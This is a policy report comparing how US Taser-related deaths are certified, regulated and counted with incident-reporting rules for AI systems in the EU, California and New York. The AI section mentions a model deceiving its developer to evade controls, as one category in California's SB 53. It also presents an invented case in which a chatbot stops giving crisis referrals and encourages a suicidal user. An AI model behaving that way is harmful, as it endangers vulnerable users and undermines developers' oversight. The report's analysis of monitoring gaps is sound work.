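# Taser injury reporting as a precedent for monitoring harm from deployed AI systems

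## Tasers, death certificates and AI incidents: the background

A Taser is a hand-held electroshock weapon that the American company Axon, known until 2017 as Taser International, sells mainly to police. Many US police forces adopted it after 2000 as a safer alternative to guns. The Congressional Research Service's *Stun Guns, TASERs, and other Conducted Energy Devices* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that officers commonly use such weapons on people who resist arrest, are intoxicated or mentally unwell, or are unruly in jail. Most of those who died afterwards had a health condition or drugs in their blood that might explain the death without the weapon. Some AI systems resemble the Taser in these ways. Companies sell driving software as safer than a human driver, and people in distress confide in chatbots. When a crash or a suicide follows, the software is one possible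 cause among several. The Taser has a longer history, with more than forty years of reported deaths, so it can show how well a country counts such harm when no one is required to.

### The weapon

On most models, pulling the trigger fires two barbed darts, each connected to the weapon by a thin wire. Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan (2022) explain in *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* that the upper dart flies straight while the lower one angles downward, so the gap between them widens with distance, up to a range of 21 to 25 feet depending on the model. Once both darts lodge in skin or clothing, they complete a circuit, and the weapon sends very short pulses through the body between them, about 19 a second on a typical model. The current stimulates the nerves that control the muscles, which makes the muscles contract involuntarily.

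The farther apart the darts land, the more of the body seizes up. When they are more than about 9 inches (23 cm) apart, the person stiffens, falls and loses voluntary control of movement. When they are closer together, the main effect is pain. An officer can also press the front of the weapon against someone, a technique called drive-stun, which hurts but does not incapacitate. Drive-stun seems to be rare in Britain. Police in England and Wales used it fewer than 80 times in the year to March 2021, compared with nearly 3,250 firings of darts.

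A standard shock lasts five seconds, and each further trigger pull adds five more (Kunz, Ho and colleagues, 2025, *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*). "He was Tasered" can therefore mean a few seconds of local pain or half a minute of whole-body contraction. Anyone investigating a death needs to know the mode, the position of the darts and the number of cycles.

Bleetman and colleagues list injuries from uncontrolled falls and small burns among the physical effects of Tasers. Researchers still disagree about how often the current disturbs the heart. By 2022, one death in Britain had been attributed to the Taser alone, after the discharge ignited fuel that the man had poured over himself. In a small number of other British deaths, the shock was a contributing cause, meaning that it helped cause the death but would not have been enough on its own.

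Reaves's *Local Police Departments, 2013*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, found that the share of American local police departments authorising conducted energy weapons (the generic name, which includes stun guns of other makes) rose from 7% in 2000 to 81% in 2013. By 2020 the figure was 93.5% in a survey that also covered county and state agencies. These figures don't measure how often officers fire the weapons. In Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chief executive, Rick Smith, writes that someone in the United States fires a cartridge from the newest model, the TASER 10, about every 30 seconds, which works out at roughly a million a year. The number of people shocked must be much lower, because the TASER 10 fires one dart per trigger pull and needs two in the target to deliver a shock, and because Smith does not separate field use from training.

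Whether a Taser is "safer" also depends on what it replaces. Axon markets it as an alternative to the firearm, and the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, defines a less-than-lethal weapon as one with less potential to kill or seriously injure than conventional lethal police weapons "when used as designed and intended". Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Use of Less-than-Lethal Weapons* (2025) records the observation that officers regularly use such weapons where the violence is low and a gun might not be justified. Using a Taser instead of a gun almost certainly saves lives on average, but using one instead of talking for another ten minutes may not. Deaths from gunfire between police and public fell by nearly 10% from their peak in 2025, though Smith says it is "too early to claim direct causation".

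### From a death to a statistic

A local or state medical examiner or coroner, not a federal official, decides whether a Taser killed someone. Medical examiners are physicians, but in some places coroners are elected officials without medical training. State laws differ on which deaths these officials must investigate. The National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that compiles US death statistics, lists the typical ones in its handbook for certifiers: violent deaths, suspicious or unusual deaths, and sudden or unattended deaths from natural disease. A death during an arrest nearly always fits one of these categories.

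The investigator can draw on an autopsy, toxicology, police reports and conversations with the family. The handbook warns that even a thorough autopsy may not reveal a cause, and a Taser leaves little for a pathologist to find. Kunz and colleagues shocked 14 volunteers at an Axon training course for 20 to 30 seconds each and found only the punctures from the darts, with no electrical burns. The study was small and the darts were placed by hand, but it suggests that a pathologist can tell where darts landed and almost nothing about how long the current ran. The investigator depends on the weapon's data and the officers to establish the duration.

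The certifier then records the cause of death in two parts. Part I is a causal chain, with the immediate cause on the top line, what caused it on the next line, and so on down to the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain. Part II lists other conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of the chain. "Cardiac arrest" is not an acceptable entry in the chain because it only confirms that the person died.

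One of the handbook's worked examples shows how much this leaves to the certifier's judgment. A 32-year-old man is found in brambles beside a road, thrashing about and grinding his teeth, with a temperature of 103°F. He dies in an emergency room, and toxicology points to cocaine. The example doesn't involve police, but the man closely resembles the people officers use Tasers on. If an officer had shocked him three times, one certifier might enter cocaine toxicity in Part I and the shocks in Part II. Another might include the shocks in the causal chain in Part I, and a third who thought they had no effect would leave them out. When there are two competing sequences, the National Center for Health Statistics tells certifiers to put the one with the greatest impact in Part I, and it acknowledges that the alternatives can lead to very different codes.

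From here on, a *death after Taser use* means any death that followed a Taser shock, whatever the cause. A *Taser-attributed death* is one for which a medical examiner or coroner named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. The death of the man in the brambles would count as a death after Taser use on all three certificates, but as Taser-attributed on only two.

The certifier then classifies the manner of death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. An officer who fires a Taser intends to cause pain and loss of control, but hardly ever death. The handbook, using definitions from the National Association of Medical Examiners, says a homicide results from a deliberate act by another person "to cause fear, harm, or death". Intent to kill is not required, so the definition seems to fit a Taser shock. An accident is a death with little or no evidence of intent to harm,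 and a certifier who gives most weight to the unintended outcome may choose that instead. "Natural" is for deaths due wholly or almost wholly to disease or ageing. A certifier who lists an injury anywhere on the form, even in Part II, has to state whether it arose by accident, suicide or homicide, or that this could not be determined, so listing the shock as an injury makes "natural" hard to justify.

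On a death certificate, "homicide" means death at another person's hands, which is not necessarily a crime, though newspaper readers and some newspapers take it to mean one. *Homicide (manner of death)*, an entry in the forensic lexicon of the US standards institute NIST, calls the term "neutral" and leaves the question of criminal intent to the courts. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *Manners of Death* gives the example of an officer who kills someone in the line of duty, which is a homicide but not necessarily a murder.

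The whole entry is an opinion, and the certifier signs a statement that includes the words "in my opinion". The National Center for Health Statistics accepts that opinions will vary between officials. It lets them write "probable" before a cause and expects them to amend the certificate if later findings change their opinion.

Finally, state registries send the certificates to the National Center for Health Statistics, which assigns each death up to 20 codes from the International Classification of Diseases. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) describes this process, in which a computer program picks the codes from the certifier's words and trained coders handle what it cannot. Deaths from injuries that police inflict in the course of their work belong under "legal intervention", which does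 not indicate whether the force was lawful. If the certifier never mentions the police, neither the program nor the coders have a basis for choosing that category.

Feldman and colleagues traced what happened to 46 deaths from 2015 that the newspaper *The Guardian* had listed as killings by police with a Taser. They looked up each person's death record and noted the coded cause:

| Cause as coded | Deaths |
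|---|---|
| Assault | 10 |
| Accident | 10 |
| Undetermined intent, or cause missing | 8 |
| Circulatory or respiratory disease | 7 |
| Legal intervention | 6 |
| Mental or behavioural disorder | 5 |

The national statistics classified only six of the 46 deaths as deaths at police hands. Feldman and colleagues count the other 40 as misclassified. That would be hardly controversial for shootings, where the cause of death is clear, but for Taser deaths it assumes that the shock played a part, which is disputed. If a man died of heart disease and the shock played no part, "circulatory disease" is the right code. The table is therefore better evidence that the deaths were spread across different codes than that they were coded wrongly.

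The code alone would not have identified even the six as Taser deaths, because the version of the classification used for deaths has no separate entry for the weapon. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, added entries for conducted energy devices to the version used for hospital injuries in its *ICD-10-CM External Cause Injuries Index 2020 Addenda*, with separate codes for an injured suspect, officer or bystander.

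### AI incidents, monitoring and under-reporting

*Post-market monitoring* means collecting evidence of harm from a product after it is in use. For AI systems, the usual unit of evidence is the *AI incident*, an event in which a system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definition many others borrow, counts only events in which the system "directly or indirectly" led to actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses, and requires only an alleged harm in which an AI system "is implicated". Laws in the European Union, California and New York define more narrowly what companies must report.

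The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident resembles "death after Taser use" because it includes cases whose cause hasn't been settled. The OECD's definition is closer to "Taser-attributed death", but it doesn't specify an official to determine the cause. There is no general equivalent of the death certificate for AI incidents, with a fixed form, a signature and a single list of codes. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, none has been applied to all its entries.

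Companies monitor their AI systems by running automated filters over inputs and outputs and reviewing the logs later. Public databases track incidents from outside, mostly through news reports and submissions. Neither method catches everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were production faults that somebody eventually noticed. Harm spread thinly over many users may never trigger an alert, and then the record depends on the people affected reporting it.

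A harm is *known but under-reported* when people recognise that it occurs but do not know how often. One well-described case can be enough to establish the kind of harm, but measuring its frequency requires a rule about what to count, someone to count it, and some idea of how many people were exposed. Deaths after Taser use have been known but under-reported since the 1980s. The press had reported one by 1983, yet in late 2024 the Congressional Research Service could still find little public data on how police or civilians used the weapons. In some ways this is a more awkward problem than a harm nobody has thought of, because a familiar harm of unknown frequency is as easy to exaggerate as it is to dismiss as rare.

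### Chronology

- **1974:** The inventor Jack Cover completes the first Taser, which fires its darts with gunpowder.
- **1983:** The first press report of a death after Taser use appears.
- **1993:** Rick Smith and his brother found the company that becomes Axon; Tasers powered by compressed nitrogen reach the public market.
- **2003:** The company launches the X26 model, and British police begin using Tasers.
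- **2013:** Four in five local US police departments authorise conducted energy weapons.
- **2015:** *The Guardian* starts The Counted, a list of people killed by US police.
- **2017:** Reuters's count of deaths after police Taser use passes 1,000.
- **2023:** The American College of Emergency Physicians withdraws its support for "excited delirium", a diagnosis once common for agitated people who died under restraint.
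- **2024:** The OECD publishes its definition of an AI incident; the US Department of Justice begins a study of deaths linked to police use of conducted energy devices.
- **2026:** New York adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident" for the most advanced AI models.

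## Who must report harm, and on what suspicion

A manufacturer has to report a death only if its product falls into a category that some regulator oversees. For most household goods in the United States, that regulator is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972. The CPSC oversees "consumer products", a term whose definition the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes as broad, with explicit exceptions for a number of goods that other agencies regulate. Guns are one of the exceptions. Cavataro (2024), in *Regulating Guns as Products*, imagines a defect that makes a weapon fire without warning. The maker of an air rifle with that defect would have to notify the Commission promptly and recall the rifle, but the maker of a firearm would not. It therefore mattered whether a Taser counted as a gun, and in the mid-1970s the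 Commission's lawyers gave opposite answers within five months.

### How the Taser left product safety law

Early Tasers fired their darts with gunpowder. The Consumer Product Safety Act excludes anything that falls under a federal excise tax on pistols, revolvers, firearms and ammunition, so lawyers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to decide whether the Taser was a firearm. Their advisory opinion of 7 November 1975, *Jurisdiction over the Taser Public Defender*, concluded that it wasn't. It relied on an official at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, who had argued in reply to an October 1973 inquiry that the darts were not projectiles. Less than a grain of powder drove them, and they left the weapon well below the 125 to 170 feet per second that Army researchers thought necessary to break bare skin. They also stayed attached to the weapon by wires. Since no other exclusion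 applied, the Commission could regulate the Taser.

Berenson (2004), in an investigation for *The New York Times*, reported that the Commission concluded in 1975 that the Taser probably would not harm healthy people. McBride and Tedder (2005), in *Efficacy and Safety of Electrical Stun Devices*, date the Commission's safety review to 1976 and call it the last by any federal regulator. The finding had limited value for later models because, by Berenson's figures, the weapon reviewed was 11% as powerful as the M26, which most police officers with a Taser were carrying in 2004, and because many of the people officers shock are not healthy.

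On 18 March 1976 ATF reversed its position and announced that the Taser was a firearm. ATF (1976) explained in a formal ruling that the darts were projectiles even though they remained on their wires, and that an explosive expelled them, which was all the statute required. Four days after the announcement, the CPSC's lawyers withdrew their November opinion. In the replacement, *Jurisdiction over the Taser Public Defender*, Michael (1976) argued that agencies usually give great weight to the views of the agency that administers a law, and suggested that the Commission defer to ATF. The dispute was about whether a dart on a wire is a projectile, and neither ATF's ruling nor the new opinion weighed the risk of injury. The outcome moved the Taser from an agency concerned with injuries to one concerned with who makes, sells and owns guns.

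ATF applied the ruling to weapons made on or after 1 May 1976. It also placed the Taser in a category of the National Firearms Act that requires registration and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a $200 tax on making each weapon. Berenson writes that this essentially outlawed Tasers for civilians, and that no federal safety standard ever followed.

### The nitrogen models

In 1993 the company that became Axon sent ATF a new model, the Air Taser, which used compressed nitrogen instead of gunpowder. ATF decided on 30 November that it was not a firearm. The following year Jack Cover, the Taser's inventor, wrote on the company's behalf that the production version would use carbon dioxide, and ATF replied that this did not change its decision. ATF (1998) confirmed the decision when the company changed its name to Taser International.

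By the reasoning of 1976, this should have returned the weapon to the CPSC's jurisdiction, because the only ground for excluding it no longer applied. TASER International agreed, telling investors in its annual report for 2005 that its devices were "consumer products regulated by the United States Consumer Product Safety Commission". There is little sign that the Commission regulated them. Berenson found in 2004 that Tasers "fall between two federal agencies and are essentially unregulated". In 2005, writing after a conference co-sponsored by a company in the industry, McBride and Tedder concluded that no federal body had asserted oversight of stun devices. *Taser Weapons* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, summarised the existing federal rules. These came from the Army, which restricted Tasers on certain bases, and from the airport security agency.

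So the Commission probably had jurisdiction over the nitrogen models and did not use it. If the company described its products correctly, the company also had a duty to report. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to inform the Commission immediately (within 24 hours, under the regulations) once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

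This duty probably would not have produced many reports. Most Tasers went to police forces, and a model that only police can buy is arguably not a consumer product. Sales to private buyers had brought in at most $1.7 million a year since 2000, while analysts expected total sales of $60 million in 2004. The company also denied that there was anything to report. Rick Smith, its chief executive then and now (Berenson calls him Patrick), told Berenson that the Taser "has never caused a death". The legal test is objective, so that belief would not have excused the company if the information it held reasonably supported the opposite conclusion. But the manufacturer applies the test first, and a company that sincerely believes its product is harmless is unlikely to report unless the Commission challenges it.

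Other rules governed who could own, carry or ship Tasers. In 2005 New Jersey still banned them even for police, seven states prohibited private citizens from having them, and exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The nearest thing to an injury report was in the manufacturer's warranty. The company encouraged private buyers to fire the weapon, drop it and run, and promised a free replacement to anyone who then filed a police report describing the incident. By 2004 police officers had also told the company about nearly 5,000 uses of the M26, though it said the true number was much higher. The manufacturer therefore had a partial record of Taser use when state and federal agencies had none.

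The newest police model, the TASER 10, has changed category again because it uses an explosive propellant. That makes it a firearm under the Gun Control Act, although its rifled bore keeps it out of the National Firearms Act. If the CPSC's lawyers still followed their 1976 opinion, they would conclude that the Commission has no authority over it.

### What the federal government collects

Police forces could report deaths even if the manufacturer does not. The FBI's National Use-of-Force Data Collection covers incidents in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or in which an officer fires a gun at a person. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service reports that 72% of law enforcement agencies were taking part in September 2024 and that the FBI will not release incident data until 80% do. The threshold presumably guards against misleading totals, but it also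 means that agencies that don't take part keep everyone else's records from the public. Even a complete collection couldn't show how many people police had shocked with Tasers, because the great majority of shocks cause no serious injury and would be left out.

The Death in Custody Reporting Act comes closer to an obligation. States that receive a major federal justice grant must tell the Attorney General every quarter about anyone who died in prison or jail, under arrest, or in the process of being arrested. The Attorney General can cut the grant by up to 10% if a state fails to comply. States must report these deaths whatever the cause, even if no one suspects the Taser. In that respect, the Act is better for finding disputed deaths than a rule that requires someone to judge the cause first.

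But the Act was not designed to find Taser deaths. States must report the person's name and demographic details, the time and place of death, the agency involved and a brief description of the circumstances. The report shows that a Taser was used only if someone mentions it in the description. Compliance is also poor. In 2022 GAO auditors compared one year of state reports with prison websites and a public database, and found 990 deaths the states had not reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, there are still no comprehensive reporting requirements for the use of conducted energy devices by police or civilians.

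In 2024, the Justice Department began studying the risk of death when police use these weapons. The study can improve knowledge of past deaths, but it doesn't require anyone to report future ones. It also leaves out civilian use, and the Congressional Research Service found no federal research on deaths involving such use.

### Electric shocks as medical treatment

Makers of some electroshock devices do have a duty to report deaths, because they sell the devices as treatment and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them as medical devices. Doctors use one such device in electroconvulsive therapy, passing a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure, usually to treat severe depression. Staff at a residential centre use another in aversive conditioning, shocking a disabled person by remote control after the person has hurt themselves or attacked someone.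 Prison officers use a stun belt in a similar way, by remote control while the prisoner wears it around the waist. If a resident died after a shock from the conditioning device, its manufacturer would have to consider whether to notify the FDA. The stun belt's maker would have no such duty if a prisoner died, although both devices affect the body in much the same way.

The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists a "stun gun" as "Not Classified" and describes it as a machine that uses microwave radiation, which is not how a Taser works. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless cites the entry as evidence that the agency classifies such weapons.

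Under Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a medical device manufacturer must report when it receives information that reasonably suggests that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. This covers any case in which the device was or may have been a factor, even through user error. The manufacturer need not report if it has information from which a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. Filing a report is not an admission that the device was to blame. The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals and nursing homes have 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer.

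Taser International was in the opposite position. Berenson counted at least 50 deaths after Taser use between 2001 and mid-2004. Medical examiners had said the Taser was partly responsible for at least two of them, and under the FDA's rule the company would have had to report both. It would probably have had to report most of the others too, because many autopsies were unfinished or unavailable and it could seldom have ruled out the weapon.

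Two deaths from June 2004 show how the rule would have worked. Jerry Pickens, an unarmed 55-year-old in Louisiana, was walking back into his house when officers shocked him from behind. He stiffened, fell and hit his head on a cement path. The fall alone makes the Taser a possible factor, whether or not the current affected his heart. Kris Lieberman, 32, died in a Pennsylvania field after two shocks. The company said that he had kept fighting briefly and that a police defibrillator showed his heart was not fibrillating (quivering without pumping blood) when he collapsed. His parents said the state police had told them only that he collapsed after the shocks. The company might have found a doctor to rule the Taser out on its version of events, so a low threshold for suspicion leaves the manufacturer some discretion but requires it to have a medical reason for not reporting.

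But a legal duty to report does not guarantee reports. In 1986 Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely it was to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths themselves. For about two decades the FDA also allowed some manufacturers to file summaries outside its public database. When it released those files in 2019, they covered more than five million incidents that doctors and researchers had missed when they searched the public database.

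A duty to report also does not ensure that a regulator can act on what it learns. The FDA banned the aversive conditioning devices in 2020. An appeals court overturned the ban in 2021 because the agency had no power to ban a device for one use while allowing it for others. Congress gave it that power at the end of 2022, and the FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024.

### Reporting duties for AI companies

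AI companies' duties also depend on how the law classifies their products. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI-specific incidents as of May 2026. Most of the world's AI systems fall outside these laws.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report any "serious incident" to the national authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues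 list the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

For a death, the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal relationship, and no later than 10 days after it becomes aware of the serious incident. "Suspects" is a low threshold, close to the FDA's "may have". The 10-day deadline is weaker because an event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. A provider that sees no connection can say it was aware of a death but not of a serious incident. Rick Smith's view of the Taser in 2004 would have supported this argument. A regulator could object that a reasonable company would have suspected a link, but the regulator would first have to hear about the death from someone else.

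The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. It treats a cause as indirect when, for example, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result to give the wrong treatment. The guidance is more helpful for diagnosis software, where harm depends on one professional's decision, than for cases where harm depends on the state of mind of the person who dies.

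In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August of that year to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 has little or nothing to apply to in practice.

A separate duty, in Article 55, already applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must report relevant information about serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including 10 days for a death, counted from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the duty falls on the model's provider, not on companies that deploy it. If a small firm builds a companion app on another company's model and learns of a death, Article 55 does not require the firm to report it, and the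 developer that has the reporting duty may never find out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The term covers four kinds of event:

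- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

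SB 53 requires a developer to report deception even if no one has been harmed. But it sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition of an incident and requires reports within 72 hours. An earlier version of the Act tied reports to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

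California's SB 243, also from 2025, is narrower and was written with suicide in mind. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, but they do not have to report deaths.

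Even when reports exist, the public may not see them. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure.

A regulator can require reports without asking anyone to judge the cause of the harm. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving software had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies did not have to decide whether the software was at fault. A similar rule would suit the Taser, since an agency could report every death within, say, a day of a shock. Such a rule would be much harder to write for chatbots, because a person may use one every day for months and the company usually doesn't learn that a user has died. A rule for chatbots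 has to rely on what was in the conversations or on somebody's suspicion.

### One death under each rule

Suppose a 30-year-old man loses his job and spends several months confiding in a general-purpose chatbot. He has a history of depression and has been drinking heavily. Early on, the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line. Late in a very long conversation, it stops giving the number and responds warmly to his messages about suicide without discouraging him. He kills himself. His sister finds the conversation and sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. The company also developed the underlying model, which is one of the most capable available.

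The case is invented, but it resembles accounts in several lawsuits against chatbot companies. It also has the features that made Taser deaths hard to attribute: an existing illness, a drug (here alcohol), and a product that may have made things worse. The table assumes that he lived where each rule applies and that SB 243 and the RAISE Act are fully in effect.

| Rule | Who would report | Is a report of this death required? | Deadline |
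|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | No. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk | 10 days, if it were |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Probably, if the company accepts that the model was involved | Without undue delay; 10 days under the voluntary code |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Almost certainly not | 15 days for incidents that qualify |
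| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Almost certainly not | 72 hours for incidents that qualify |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operator | No. The operator reports only its protocols and its total of crisis referrals | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| FDA device reporting (Part 803) | Manufacturer | No. The chatbot is not a medical device | 30 days, if it were |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Manufacturer | Doubtful. The Act covers "articles", and software alone may not be one | 24 hours, if it were |
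| FBI use-of-force collection | Police agency, voluntarily | No. No police officer used force | None |
| Death in Custody Reporting Act | State | No. He was not in custody | Quarterly |

Article 55 is the only rule with a good chance of producing a report, and even then much depends on the company. Its lawyers could argue that depression, alcohol and unemployment explain the death and that the model did not lead to it, even indirectly. The sister's message makes that argument harder to sustain because it alerted the company to the conversation, which the company might otherwise have had no reason to review.

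It would stretch the phrase a long way to call the death a loss of control under SB 53 because the chatbot ignored the safety behaviour its developer had trained into it. A model that gives a bad answer to a user is still running where its developer put it, and the developer can switch it off. The catastrophe provision does not cover the death either, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A hundred similar suicides in separate conversations would presumably count as a hundred incidents, each far below the threshold. Deaths after Taser use also accumulated one at a time, in different towns, and the total passed 1,000 without any single event reaching that threshold.

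SB 243 would count the chatbot's referral of the man to a crisis line in the company's annual total, but not its later failure to refer him, which is the event that most needs reporting. A company whose chatbot stopped making referrals would report zero, and an official reading the report could not tell whether its users were well or its safeguards had failed. The required description of the company's protocols would not resolve this, because it covers only what the system is meant to do.

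As with the stun belt and the conditioning device, the duty to report depends on what the maker says the product is for. If the company had sold the chatbot as a treatment for depression, the FDA could regulate it as a medical device, and the sister's message would almost certainly count as information suggesting that the chatbot may have contributed to a death. The company would then have 30 days to report the death, even if the man's conversation had been exactly the same. Mengesha and colleagues note that as of May 2026 the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, and that many people use general-purpose chatbots for health anyway.

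## Which events count as cases

The US government is supposed to track deaths during arrests, but its records are too incomplete to show how many followed Taser use. Organisations that did their own counts each set their own rules, and by 2017 their totals ranged from 24 to 1,005. Some of that gap comes from how thoroughly each one searched, but most comes from differences in the *case definition*, the rule for deciding which events to count.

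### The early lists

*The Arizona Republic*, a Phoenix newspaper, compiled one of the first lists. By March 2005 it included 101 deaths in the United States and Canada since 1999, according to Truth Not Tasers' *Scrutiny mounting on Taser use* (2005), a campaign website's copy of one of the newspaper's stories. Medical examiners had called the Taser a cause of death in three cases and a contributing factor in six, and could not rule it out in three more.

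The list had grown to 167 deaths by January 2006, when *167 cases of death following stun-gun use* (Anglen, 2006) summarised each one. The newspaper used autopsy reports, police reports, news stories and the company's records. It requested an autopsy report in every case and received 50. This time it gave a single figure, 27, for deaths in which the examiner blamed the Taser at least in part or could not rule it out. Officials said the weapon was not a factor in another 35, which leaves 105 with no clear answer.

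The newspaper counted any death "following" a police Taser strike, so its list includes some odd cases. One is a six-month-old fetus that died after police shocked the pregnant mother in the back. The coroner had difficulty linking the death to the shock and named the mother's methamphetamine use as a contributing factor. Another is a man who had slashed his wrists before police found him. The coroner ruled his death a suicide and noted that he was still talking half an hour after the shock. At least two entries are unidentified men for whom the newspaper cited only Taser International as the source for the cause of death.

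The human rights group Amnesty International used much the same rule for the United States alone, and it too listed the man with the slashed wrists. Its *List of Deaths Following Use of Stun Weapons in US Law Enforcement* (2008) covers every reported death after a police Taser strike from June 2001 to August 2008. Amnesty drew no conclusions about the causes and conceded that drug overdoses or other factors probably explained some of the deaths. It included those deaths because it believed the Taser could not always be ruled out, even when a medical examiner had named another cause. *USA Stun Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2008), which Amnesty published that December, gives a total of more than 330 deaths, including more than 40 in which coroners had listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. By the end of 2016, Amnesty had counted at least 700 deaths.

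Amnesty's 2008 list is useful despite its loose rule for including deaths, because for many of them it records the official cause, the number of shocks, any other restraint used and the time between the shock and the collapse. Readers who think Amnesty included too many deaths can remove the cases they object to and recount.

Anyone counting Taser-attributed deaths would still have to interpret the certificates. In 2002 a 46-year-old man died in Mobile, Alabama, after police shocked him. The medical examiner wrote that his heart rhythm had failed during excited delirium "and following electrical shock from Taser". "Following" might mean that the shock helped to kill him or only that it came first. So even a count of the deaths that officials attributed to Tasers depends partly on who interprets the certificates.

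### Reuters and the manufacturer

In 2017 Reuters used a stricter definition than Amnesty but still found more deaths, counting 1,005 between 1983 and the end of July 2017. Its reporters included a death only if they could identify the person and confirm from court documents, police reports, other public records or credible news accounts that officers had used a Taser. They excluded more than three dozen deaths that appeared on other lists.

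Mark Lee died in an encounter with police in Rochester, New York, in 2006. His family said officers had used a Taser on him, which the police disputed. Reuters excluded his death after the family's lawyer said they had been unable to prove the Taser use "definitively". Reuters also excluded people who were shot with a gun after being shocked with a Taser, except in six cases where a wrongful death lawsuit cited the Taser or an autopsy had ruled out the gunshot as the primary cause of death.

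Reuters did include 17 people who choked on bags of drugs while officers were shocking them. It asked several pathologists whether a shock would make choking more likely. They disagreed, but most thought it possible, and Reuters counted the cases on that basis. It required proof that a shock had happened, which was the question in Mark Lee's case, but accepted a possibility that the shock had contributed to the choking.

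Reuters reached a larger total under its stricter rule mainly because it looked in more places. Peter Eisler, one of the reporters, says in MuckRock's *How Reuters used public information to build the most comprehensive database* that lawsuits revealed scores of deaths that local news had never covered, while Amnesty had relied "almost exclusively on news accounts". That may be how Amnesty found its cases, but its 2008 list marks many entries as having an autopsy. The Reuters total also goes back to 1983, while Amnesty's starts in 2001.

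Reuters then sought the official ruling on each death. It obtained rulings for 712 of the 1,005 deaths: 278 from full autopsies, 348 from officials who gave the findings in writing or over the phone, and 86 from other records. Officials listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of those rulings, or 21%.

The share of all 1,005 deaths in which a ruling named the Taser is uncertain because the rulings for 293 of them are missing. It could range from 15% (153 deaths), if none of the missing rulings named the Taser, to 44% (446 deaths), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If the missing rulings resembled the ones Reuters found, about 63 of them would name the Taser, bringing the total to 216. The true figure may be a little lower, because some of the rulings Reuters found came from court documents, and families are presumably more likely to sue when an official has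 blamed the weapon. But many rulings are missing because states restrict access to autopsies, which is unrelated to whether the rulings named the Taser.

These percentages measure how often officials named the Taser, not how often it killed someone. Many of the autopsies described the death as "multi-factorial", and those that cited the shock often listed it among several causes. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, a 2021 systematic review, gives a later Reuters figure of 163 and notes that studies have rarely documented a shock as the sole cause of a death.

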